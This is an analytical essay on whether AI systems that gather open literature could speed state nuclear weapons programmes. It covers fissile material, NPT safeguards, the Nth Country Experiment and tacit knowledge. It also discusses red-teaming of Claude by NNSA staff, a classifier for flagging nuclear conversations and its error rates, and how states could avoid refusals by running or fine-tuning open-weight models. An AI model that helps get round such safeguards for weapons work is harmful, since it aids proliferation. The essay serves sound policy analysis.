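# Whether AI that gathers open information speeds up state nuclear weapons programmes, and what IAEA safeguards can detect

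## What a state nuclear weapons programme needs

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them. Nine states have them now: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimated that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them Russian or American. At least 29 states have made some effort towards getting nuclear weapons, 19 tried to build a bomb and 10 succeeded, according to *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*, an MIT News article on the work of the political scientist Vipin Narang. Those 10 are the nine current nuclear states and South Africa, which built weapons in the 1980s and later dismantled them.

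Building a nuclear weapon takes knowledge, some of which is public but scattered. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, above all large language models, can now find, translate, compare and combine public documents into a usable whole, which is called information aggregation. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that such models may soon replace some of the skilled personnel that a weapons programme has always needed. How much time this would save a state and whether it would make the programme harder to detect depend on what else the programme needs.

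### Fissile material

A state nuclear weapons programme needs, above all, fissile material to sustain the chain reaction in a weapon. In practice that means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains too little of the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share, most commonly by spinning uranium gas in fast centrifuges that separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How do countries create nuclear weapons* puts the boundary between low and high enrichment at 20 per cent uranium-235; power reactors run on fuel below it, and weapons use uranium far above it. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and reprocessing separates it chemically from the used fuel. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021) identifies this as the normal source of plutonium for weapons.

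Both processes also have civilian uses, which causes much of the difficulty in this field. The fissile material tables accompanying Kristensen and Korda list enrichment plants in Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil, none of which has nuclear weapons. The German plant has about 100 times the capacity of Pakistan's military plant at Kahuta. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, although most of it is in Britain and France.

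### The stages of a programme

A programme has four stages, some of which can overlap: the decision to build weapons, the acquisition of fissile material, weaponization and delivery. Each stage needs a different mix of knowledge, skilled people, equipment and material.

The decision to pursue nuclear weapons is political. To make it, a government needs knowledge and advisers who can say what a bomb would cost and whether the country's own engineers could build one. It does not yet need equipment or material. Sweden and Switzerland both pursued weapons until the late 1960s. Switzer (2024), reviewing Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*, reports that they were held back by ambivalence about the value of a bomb, not by technical trouble or foreign interference. Allison and Herzog suggest that AI could matter even at this stage, because a government that once thought the task too complex might come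 to think it feasible.

Acquiring fissile material takes all four inputs: uranium, specialised plant, the knowledge to design it and the people to run it. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), called this the greatest single obstacle for most countries. It estimated that the cheapest route to one bomb a year would cost about $200 million if a state worked openly and faced no international controls. A larger secret programme could cost 10 to 50 times as much and still fail or be discovered. Iraq had spent many billions. These prices are old, but Hickey (2021), in *Breaking down the jargon*, a guide for general readers, still described fissile material as the biggest obstacle. A state could in principle buy or steal the material for far less, but the OTA found no reliable evidence that militarily significant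 amounts had leaked from the former Soviet Union, a major worry at the time.

Weaponization turns fissile material into a usable weapon, and it depends most on knowledge and skilled people. It also needs equipment, much of which has ordinary industrial uses. The basic principles have long been public. The states that have weapons keep much of the detail secret, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that a dedicated state could reconstruct a good deal of it, given time and money. Some of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from one another and which written instructions do not fully convey. Weaponization is also the hardest stage to detect from outside. Allison and Herzog note that enrichment and reprocessing need large plants or give off detectable emissions, while weaponization can take place in small laboratories.

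Delivery means fitting the weapon to a missile or aircraft that can carry it. This takes knowledge, people and equipment, much of it from a country's aerospace industry, but no more fissile material. It can add a lot of work, though a government that only wants to test a device can postpone it. The American estimates of how long Iran would need, collected in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), cover the time to produce a device fit for testing and exclude delivery.

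### The treaty and the inspectors

The main legal barrier to a state nuclear weapons programme is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists five such members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel have nuclear weapons but do not qualify as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty's definition.

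Under the treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. In exchange, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a claim to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information for it. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons, and all members agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

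Article III of the treaty requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and accept its safeguards, the measures the agency uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These safeguards cover all the material in the state's peaceful nuclear activities, wherever it is.

The treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, as Hickey points out, so a state may lawfully build plants that could one day supply a bomb, provided it places them under safeguards. Members without weapons status may not run nuclear plants outside safeguards, apart from narrow exceptions such as naval reactors, and the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that discovering an unsafeguarded plant would probably point to an illegal weapons programme. Finding a hidden plant can therefore resolve doubts about a state's intentions that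 would remain after years of inspections at declared plants.

The treaty is in political trouble. Its 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document, even though the chair had cut the draft to the most basic principles, according to Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

### Three meanings of "help"

The claim that AI could help a state build a bomb may mean that the state would finish sooner, succeed where it would otherwise have failed, or escape notice. Each of these needs different evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment distinguished speed from success when it considered what a programme might gain by hiring experienced foreign weapons scientists. Such scientists could save time by steering colleagues away from designs that would not work, and could make success much more likely by filling gaps in the country's experience.

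Speeding up one task shortens a weapons programme only if that task was holding up the rest. According to US estimates reported by the Congressional Research Service, Iran under the 2015 nuclear agreement would have needed at least a year to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon, and about a year for the remaining steps, known as weaponization. The two could run in parallel, so the total was about a year. A tool that halved the time for weaponization would not have shortened that total, because producing the uranium would still have taken at least a year. By 2022, after the agreement had broken down, US officials estimated that Iran could produce the uranium in as little as one week, but that weaponization would still take about a year. The same tool would then have saved around six months. These figures predate the American and Israeli airstrikes of 2025 and 2026, and the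 programme's current state is unclear. The value of better information therefore depends on how much fissile material a state already has or can make quickly.

A secret programme also has to escape notice. Switzer reports from Narang's book that, of the ten states that tried to build a bomb in secret, only South Africa succeeded. Narang told MIT News that most of the others "get caught along the way", and named Libya, Iraq and Syria. Faster design work would have helped Syria little once Israel had found the reactor Syria was building, which Israeli jets bombed in 2007.

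Even careful scholars can easily confuse better tools for designing and making things with a better ability to evade detection. Allison and Herzog's mathematical model uses an index of a state's ability to evade detection, which grows at rates taken from 3D printing, computer chips and language models. Those are mostly rates at which design and manufacturing tools improve. Allison and Herzog argue that such tools make a programme less visible, which is a fair reason to expect some link, but not to expect the tools and the ability to evade detection to improve at the same pace.

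### Why a state is not a terrorist group

A state has scientists, money and territory, while a terrorist group has little of any of them on the scale needed to make fissile material. By the Office of Technology Assessment's figures, even a simple plant for making it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the plant would also need an industrial base around it. Even a well-informed group would almost certainly have to steal or buy the material.

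Information alone helps a state less, since its own specialists could find and read much of the open literature anyway. The gain from an AI system, usually called uplift, is measured against what the same user could achieve without it, and a state with a nuclear industry can already achieve a lot. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced NPT members that fully understand how to produce nuclear fuel and fissile material but have not built weapons. Knowledge alone clearly does not lead a country to build a bomb. While the 2015 agreement was in force, the Arms Control Association's *Iran and the Steps to Building Nuclear Weapons* argued that verifiable limits on Iran's material were all the more vital because Iran probably had the knowledge already.

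But a state can do far more with whatever it does learn. It can assign a hundred engineers to a promising idea, fund the failed attempts, and build what works. States also differ in how much they could gain. Japan would presumably learn little about enrichment from a language model. A country with few nuclear engineers might learn a lot but lack the plant and the people to use it. The largest gains may be in countries with money and general industry but patchy nuclear experience, though this is a guess.

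Territory cuts both ways. It gives a state room to build, and it also gives inspectors and satellites something to look at.

### Hedging, hiding and sprinting

The kind of help a state would want depends on how it pursues nuclear weapons. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2017) criticised scholars for mostly asking why states want these weapons and largely ignoring how they pursue them. He distinguished four strategies, which he later developed in a book.

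A hedging state builds up the capability to make a nuclear weapon, often inside a civilian programme, but stops short of making one. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022), another review of the book, describes three types of hedger. Technical hedgers, such as Argentina and Brazil, face no acute threat and keep the option open. Insurance hedgers, such as Japan, rely on a powerful ally's protection and would reconsider if that protection failed. Hard hedgers, such as Sweden and Switzerland in the past, face a threat without such protection but lack domestic agreement on building a weapon.

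Sprinting means building a weapon openly and as fast as possible, which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India all did. These states were too strong for others to stop. Hiding means building the weapon in secret and hoping to reveal it only once it is finished. In sheltered pursuit, the remaining strategy, a major power ignores or protects the programme because it wants something else from the state, as the United States did with Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Israel and North Korea also used this strategy.

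Switzer notes that sprinting is open only to major powers, all of which already have the bomb. Narang expects hedgers and hiders to be the prominent cases of the coming decades. AI would appeal to a hedger because it could shorten the time between a future decision to build a weapon and having one, and much of the preparation is legal. A hider's main need is to avoid detection. Allison and Herzog expect some hedgers to become hiders if they come to believe that detection has weakened.

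The scheme is useful, but it is not a forecasting tool. Narang's model correctly sorts more than 85 per cent of the historical cases, by his own account in MIT News, but their outcomes were already known. Switzer calls it a heuristic and finds some circularity in it, since a state usually wants the bomb because it feels threatened, and the model starts with whether the state faces a threat. Shaw adds that it does not address the majority of states, which never seriously considered a weapon. The historical cases also include only one state that succeeded by hiding its programme, which is little to generalise from.

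The effect of AI depends on several open questions. How much does a system that gathers open information add to what a state's own specialists would have found? How much of the engineering cannot be learned from documents? Does better planning save much time if fissile material is slow to produce and hard to hide? What can IAEA inspectors detect at declared and undeclared sites, and how well have they and the intelligence services done in the past? Can export controls still keep equipment from reaching these programmes when knowledge spreads so easily? Will inspectors with their own AI keep up?

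## What AI adds by gathering and combining open information

The public literature that bears on nuclear weapons is large and badly organised. It includes physics journals, reactor textbooks, official histories, declassified reports and the memoirs of retired scientists, written over eighty years in several languages. Much of it is repetitive and some of it is wrong. A specialist who wants to use it must find the relevant pieces, judge their reliability and fit them together. AI systems can now do much of this work in hours. How much a state gains depends on how long its own specialists would have taken and how much of the information it needs has been published.

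### What the systems do

Suppose a government institute asks one of its engineers to report on a branch of nuclear technology that nobody there has worked in. An AI system breaks the question into narrower ones, searches for material in any language, reads the results and follows their references to find more. It can translate the papers, compare them and point out where two give different values for the same quantity, which may be due to a difference in units or dates, or to a misprint. It explains difficult passages at the level the reader needs, and it writes and runs programs for the calculations. An agent is a system that combines these steps to carry out a long task. It plans the task, works for hours with search tools and software, and revises the plan as it goes, sometimes with several copies dividing the work.

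AI models were already good at searching the web in early 2026. The American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that February. According to the model's technical report, *System Card* (2026), it correctly answered 84 per cent of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Several copies working together scored 87 per cent. Some of the answers had leaked online, and Anthropic found 11 questions that the copies had solved in an unintended way. When it removed the leaks and reran those questions, the copies still got 8 right.

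Models have improved since. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that in testing the newest model designed three electronic devices that worked, settled two open questions about black holes, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours. The difficulty of the physics is probably not what limits the help such a model can give a weapons programme.

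The system cards address how much faster a team works with a model like this mostly for biology and chemistry. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic asked experts in those fields to develop dangerous scenarios with the model and to score its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Across these exercises, reviewers described the model as a very reliable partner for reviewing and synthesising literature, the skill that matters most for gathering and combining open information.

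In a later exercise, teams had 16 hours to work up a plan with Claude Mythos 5.2, on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the same submissions would otherwise have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for those made with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. These figures come from passages of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). They are people's estimates, not timings of teams that worked without the model, but they suggest that the model made desk research about seven times faster. However, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

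Two or three weeks saved on one question would add up over the hundreds of questions that a new programme has to ask.

### Where they fail

Current models still make confident mistakes. Experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 documented scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. The model's first plans were optimistic, with assurances that practical obstacles would not be a problem, and it revised them readily when someone objected. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Junior scientists at the company tried the same kind of task and found that they needed their own expertise even to frame a useful question.

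Countries with patchy nuclear experience may not gain the most from AI. They have the most gaps to fill, but also the fewest people who can spot a wrong figure. A programme that spends years building a plant around a wrong figure could lose far more time than it saved by using AI to gather information.

The public record contains errors, and a model that reads all of it will also read the errors. Outsiders have published many inferences about secret programmes, and other outsiders have cited them, so ten sources that agree may all repeat one guess. A careful system can detect this by tracing the citations back, which a hurried human researcher often would not do. But it cannot determine which of two published values is right if that requires a measurement nobody has published.

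A related weakness is poor judgement about what matters. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2 as "highly capable of supporting literature review" but poorly calibrated about the relative importance of technical details. The model also cited papers that were only superficially relevant to the problem. This is a serious fault when the literature is scattered, because many true statements are of little help to an engineer who can't tell which few determine whether a design works.

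States with nuclear weapons keep much of their experience secret, so AI cannot find it by searching open sources. This limit is less certain for the newest models than it was for older ones, because a system that solves open problems in physics may also work out some results that governments withheld. The state would still have to test these predictions with equipment and people, and those people would need some tacit knowledge.

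### The Nth Country Experiment

The fear that open sources might be enough to develop a bomb predates AI. By 1960 France had become the fourth country to test a bomb, and American analysts began to speak of the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of others might follow. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, set out to learn what such a country could do without secret information. It gave the task to young physicists with new doctorates, who had little or no experience of nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

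The physicists David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the project. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular post at the laboratory. Their job was to produce a credible design for a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, meaning that a small number of such weapons would give a small nation some influence in its foreign relations. They could use any open literature and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid all contact with classified information. To help ensure this, the managers made them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report on the project, explained that a colleague who knew the answer could have given it away by raising an eyebrow. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University, has published the surviving documents.

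The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three years part-time, or about three person-years in all. The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later, and in April 1967 the laboratory held a "hypothetical test". Dobson and Selden then toured Washington and the other laboratories to brief officials. They did not learn whether the design would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore, when Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

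The experiment covered only design, which is one part of weaponization. The physicists neither had nor made any fissile material, and nobody built the weapon. A colleague who worked out the costs of a full programme concluded that the major expense was producing the plutonium. The plant would cost about $60 million in the prices of the time, then around $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The design took three person-years, so an AI system that eliminated the design work would have saved the imaginary country less labour than its plutonium plant used in a week or two.

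How far the result applies to a real state is debatable. When asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. Livermore selected its staff strictly and its postdoctoral researchers even more strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics graduates at that level. They had an excellent technical library. They also recorded some "possible security leaks", both at the laboratory and in the open literature, so they may not have been fully cut off from secret information. But two weapons experts who reviewed the project, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, pointed out that the physicists had chosen the harder of two known types of weapon partly because it was a more interesting problem. A government in a hurry would have chosen the easier type and finished sooner.

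The physicists compared themselves with the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, who were more numerous, more experienced and in some cases among the best in the world, but did not know whether a bomb was possible. Dobson and his colleagues knew that it was, and could read twenty years of publications that had not existed in 1943. Another sixty years of publications have appeared since, and machines can now read them. If three people could reach this point in 1967, a modern state could presumably get there faster. The surviving record does not show how the physicists divided their three years between reading, calculating and choosing, so it cannot be used to estimate how much faster.

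Dobson and Selden also had a weapons designer nearby who could check their answer, which a secret programme would lack. They believed their design was credible without a test, and he could confirm it because his laboratory had tested weapons. An AI system can tell a government that its design looks sound, but the evidence that AI systems make confident mistakes gives the government little reason to trust that assessment.

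### Classification by compilation

The Energy Department released part of the experiment's report in 1995, after a request from the National Security Archive. The censors removed most of the technical content and also the bibliography, even though every item in it was a public document. Presumably the department wanted to protect the selection, because a reader could have used it to find the relevant documents among everything in print.

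American secrecy rules recognise this problem through "classification by compilation". Under the presidential order that governs classification, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that merits secrecy and that the separate items do not reveal. The Atomic Energy Act is stricter and treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, or "born classified". The Livermore physicists therefore needed security clearances even to work with their own ideas. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP), recounts that in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, wrote a paper on weapon design from public sources, and that the government classified it and made it illegal to distribute. CITP raises the case because of what AI models might now write, a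 legal question that belongs with export controls.

The government's most famous attempt to enforce the rule against the press failed. In March 1979 it persuaded a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had relied on public literature, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the article contained secrets regardless of how he had obtained them. That September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur researcher containing similar information. The government dropped the case, the magazine published the article in November, and no higher court ruled on whether the ban had been lawful.

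In 2006 the US government began posting documents captured in Iraq on a public website, partly in the hope that volunteers would translate and study the many Arabic papers that official linguists had not got through. It took the site down in November, after weapons experts warned that some of the papers described Iraq's nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War in too much detail. With AI, neither the government nor anyone who had copied the documents would now need volunteers to read them.

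Both episodes depended on how much labour it took to find and understand the information. Morland spent months on his article, and the Iraqi papers were hard to use as long as few people could find the important ones and read them. Secrecy rules could rely on this to some extent, because a fact in an obscure foreign-language report was partly protected even though it was public. AI removes much of that protection. Officials can consider more carefully what a new release would add to what is already public, and AI systems could help them check. They can do little about material that went into libraries decades ago, and US classification rules don't bind a foreign institute that puts the pieces together in private.

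### Testing models for nuclear risk

A model that assembles public knowledge might also assemble something that a government regards as secret, and only people with clearances can recognise it. Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. From April 2024, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment, trying to draw dangerous answers out of it. When the tests became public that November, senior NNSA official Wendin Smith called AI "one of those game-changing technologies" and said evaluating nuclear and radiological risks was a national security imperative, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

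Anthropic's account of the partnership describes the process but gives no results from the red-teaming. This is understandable, since a list of what the model got right would be sensitive, but it leaves outsiders unable to interpret the outcome. If the model revealed no secrets, that could mean it had learned to refuse or that its training data contained none. It also would not show how much the model helps with the unclassified engineering that makes up most of a programme's work.

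The red-teaming led to a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. Anthropic built it from a list of indicators, supplied by the NNSA, that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was written so that people without clearances could see it. To test the classifier without exposing users' conversations or government secrets, Anthropic generated artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA confirmed whether the labels were right. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and its overall accuracy was 96.2 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) and other outlets rounded this to 96 per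 cent.

The three percentages show that the test used far more harmful prompts than harmless ones. If the classifier's only errors were missed harmful prompts, and these made up 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts but only 3.8 per cent of all prompts, then nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. That leaves roughly 80 harmless prompts out of about 300. The classifier raised no false alarms on those 80, which is encouraging, but the result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4 per cent.

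In real use nearly all conversations are harmless, so even a tiny rate of false alarms matters. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000. Reviewers would then face about a hundred false alarms for each real case. These rates are invented, but when Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, it did wrongly flag people who were discussing news from the Middle East. Those conversations were recognised as harmless in a further step, in which another system summarised groups of flagged conversations together. The true catches Anthropic describes were its own testers, who did not know the classifier was running. This shows that the classifier works on deliberately suspicious prompts, but a state's engineers would ask mostly about materials, machines and chemistry, as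 other engineers do.

In 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics had probed a version of its o1 model that had no safety training. OpenAI also describes two sets of questions it gave o1. On 222 multiple-choice questions about nuclear engineering and proliferation, o1 did about 20 per cent better than GPT-4o, an earlier model. The other 87 questions required expert knowledge and calculation. Multiple-choice scores are better evidence of what a model knows than of what a person could do with it, and o1 is far behind current systems.

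Anthropic's 2026 system cards give nuclear risk little space. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on radiological and nuclear risks, which starts on the same page as the section on chemical risks and the first one on biology, and biology then runs for about twelve pages. In the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the summary of catastrophic risks has headings for chemical and biological weapons and for the model's autonomy, but none for nuclear weapons. The same is true of the summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month. Anthropic explains that its published framework for managing catastrophic risks covers nuclear and radiological threats, so the lack of space does not mean that the company has stopped looking. It may think that the need for fissile material makes the danger smaller than in biology, or it may be unable to publish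 what it finds.

One passage in the Mythos 5.1 card does bear on states. Anthropic tracks the risk that a model could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, and it names weapons development as one field where this could threaten international security. The company concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached this point because AI had not doubled the pace of Anthropic's own AI research for a sustained period and the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz disputes the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, citing an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Both assessments concern AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers, so even a doubling of its pace would not imply the same for nuclear engineering, which does not.

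A controlled trial would be better evidence. It would give the same nuclear engineering tasks to two similar groups, one with a model and one without, and compare the results. Anthropic's February card lists two uplift trials in biology. Red-teaming, expert probing, question sets and classifier scores don't measure how much sooner a team would finish. A trial on civilian tasks, such as reviewing the literature on a reactor accident, could be public, but a trial on weapon design could not, at least in the United States, because the participants' work would be classified from the moment they produced it. If an American laboratory has repeated the Nth Country Experiment with an AI system, the public may have to wait decades for a heavily censored report.

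Outsiders depend on what AI companies choose to publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It assesses how open and verifiable the documents are, but doesn't test the models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, has a group on nuclear and radiological threats, but its example of misuse is an attack on a facility that processes such materials (Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*). Guarding material against thieves and saboteurs is a different problem from the one posed by a government that owns the facility.

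### What a provider can withhold from a state

Refusals, classifiers and account bans work only while the user's questions pass through the provider's computers. A government can avoid them by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own machines. The provider then cannot see the questions or switch the model off. The government can also train the model further, which can weaken its refusals or improve its answers on a subject. A state with enough computing power and talent can train a model of its own.

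Money would not be much of an obstacle. The computers needed to run an existing model for a few hundred engineers would cost a small fraction of the $200 million that the Office of Technology Assessment estimated for the cheapest weapons programme. Training a leading model from scratch costs far more, and few countries can do it, but a programme that uses AI mainly for reading and calculation does not need the best model.

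A weapons programme would have reason to run AI on its own computers even if foreign companies refused none of its requests. Its questions would show a foreign company what it was working on and where it was stuck, and that company might have to answer to a hostile government. The programme would also want to give the model its internal reports, because a model that can read both the open literature and an institute's records of its failed attempts is likely to be more useful than one that has only the literature. If the programme ran the model itself, the provider would see none of this aggregation.

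Restrictions still have some value, most of all against individuals and small groups, who may lack the equipment or patience to run a strong model themselves. They may also slow a state at the earliest stage, when a few officials are exploring the idea and have no budget yet. As long as open-weight models are weaker, restrictions also make it harder for a programme to use the most capable models. How long that lasts depends on how quickly other developers catch up and whether they release their models' weights. Anthropic sells the same model under two names, Fable for everyone and Mythos for organisations it has vetted, but the safeguards that separate them concern cybersecurity and biology.

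It is probably best to assume that a state can use AI to read open literature. Governments have more control over which new documents become public, and over the equipment and material that a programme still has to obtain.

### AI inside the weapons laboratories

Established weapons laboratories already have everything else this work needs, so they give another indication of what AI can add. In June 2026 the NNSA announced Aires Tide, an experimental vehicle for flight tests that it had developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. The agency said it went from design to flight testing on a "sharply compressed timeline" and at lower cost (NNSA (2026)). Brandon Williams, the agency's head, wrote about the vehicle in September in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams (2026)).

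This is an agency's claim about its own project, and it does not separate AI's contribution from that of the printers and supercomputers. It is still relevant because it concerns an object that was built and flown, while most of the evidence on AI and weapons concerns on-screen answers. The people who built the object had decades of test data, much of it secret, and colleagues who had done similar work. The NNSA has also wanted AI that can work with such data. Axios reported in 2025 that the NNSA had spent more than a year with Anthropic looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments.

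A new programme would start without that archive. It could buy computers and printers and run a capable model, and might well shorten some of its design work, but the model could draw only on the open literature and the programme's own short history. Aires Tide also concerns weapons delivery, not the production of fissile material.

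## Engineering skill that is not written down

Staff at an established weapons laboratory learned their work beside people who already knew how to do it, while a new programme has to train its own. Much of what such staff know is tacit knowledge, which is missing from everything an AI system can read. Physics Today's *learning to build the bomb* quotes the Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who defined it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Most of the dispute about AI is over whether this knowledge cannot be written down or just has not been. A language model cannot pass on a skill that nobody can put into words, but it may well help with one that people could describe and have never needed to.

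MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that unwritten engineering skill is crucial to developing nuclear weapons and can die out. They drew on the history of the Manhattan Project, interviews with weapon designers and the record of later programmes.

### What the designers said

In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of an atomic bomb. The first plan for the laboratory was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but much of it came from practical engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple. Oppenheimer had badly underestimated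 the work of turning the theory into a bomb, though he was not far wrong about the theory itself, since three physicists later produced a credible design on paper in the Nth Country Experiment.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only. Their article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), describes designers who had the world's fastest computers and very large simulation programs but insisted that the programs did not replace judgement. A new designer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put everything in a classified textbook but found he could not, because the subject was "too dynamic". One interviewee put the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s at about fifty,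 and another at about seventy.

The people who made the parts also had skills that were not written down. One source told the sociologists that documentation had "never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and that workers in the plants learned how to fill the gaps. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, somebody had to decide whether it mattered. In the late 1980s the designers at Livermore answered 150 to 200 such queries a month for each weapon system.

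The designers had a motive to stress judgement, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and the argument that computers could not replace experience helped their side. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognised this but replied that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The laboratories' computer specialists did not claim that their programs were enough either, though they might have been expected to defend them.

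A more serious limit is that nearly all these people had worked on compact, highly refined weapons with small margins for error. Even by the article's account, simpler weapons can tolerate larger errors. A new nuclear state would presumably start with one, so ten years of apprenticeship is a poor estimate of the training needed to build a first bomb.

### Why later programmes had to relearn

A good written description of a working bomb is not enough for a country to copy it quickly. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed a detailed account of the American design to a courier for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union also had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but it still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original.

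Britain was better placed, because more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. In 1944 British planners expected their postwar atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them working on weapons. Britain intended to copy the American bomb, but the work took five years and the result differed from the original. According to American officials, Pakistan later received a detailed, tested design from China and still needed several years to master it.

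These histories cover both weapon design and the production of fissile material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to calculate from them how long the design work takes. Livermore is better evidence on design alone. It opened in 1952 with a right to see Los Alamos's documents and a share of the national stock of fissile material, but few of its people had designed a weapon before. Its first two tests failed in 1953, a third in 1954 gave less than a tenth of the expected yield, and it had no success until March 1955. Inexperience may not explain all of the delay, since Livermore had chosen to try something new instead of copying Los Alamos.

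Every country that followed the United States seems to have succeeded in its first nuclear test, at least up to the time of the article, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against a strong version of their claim. The record suggests that relearning took years and a great many staff, but that capable states with enough of both managed it.

### Iraq and Libya

Iraq before 1991 comes closest to a historical test of information aggregation. Its team had searched the open literature thoroughly and successfully, obtained relevant computer programs, and bought advanced equipment from firms in several Western countries. Iraq also had plenty of money and a fairly large technical workforce. After some fifteen years it had produced at least five weapon designs, each better than the last, but had not settled on one. Nor had it made enough fissile material for a single bomb, as MacKenzie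 and Spinardi noted in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

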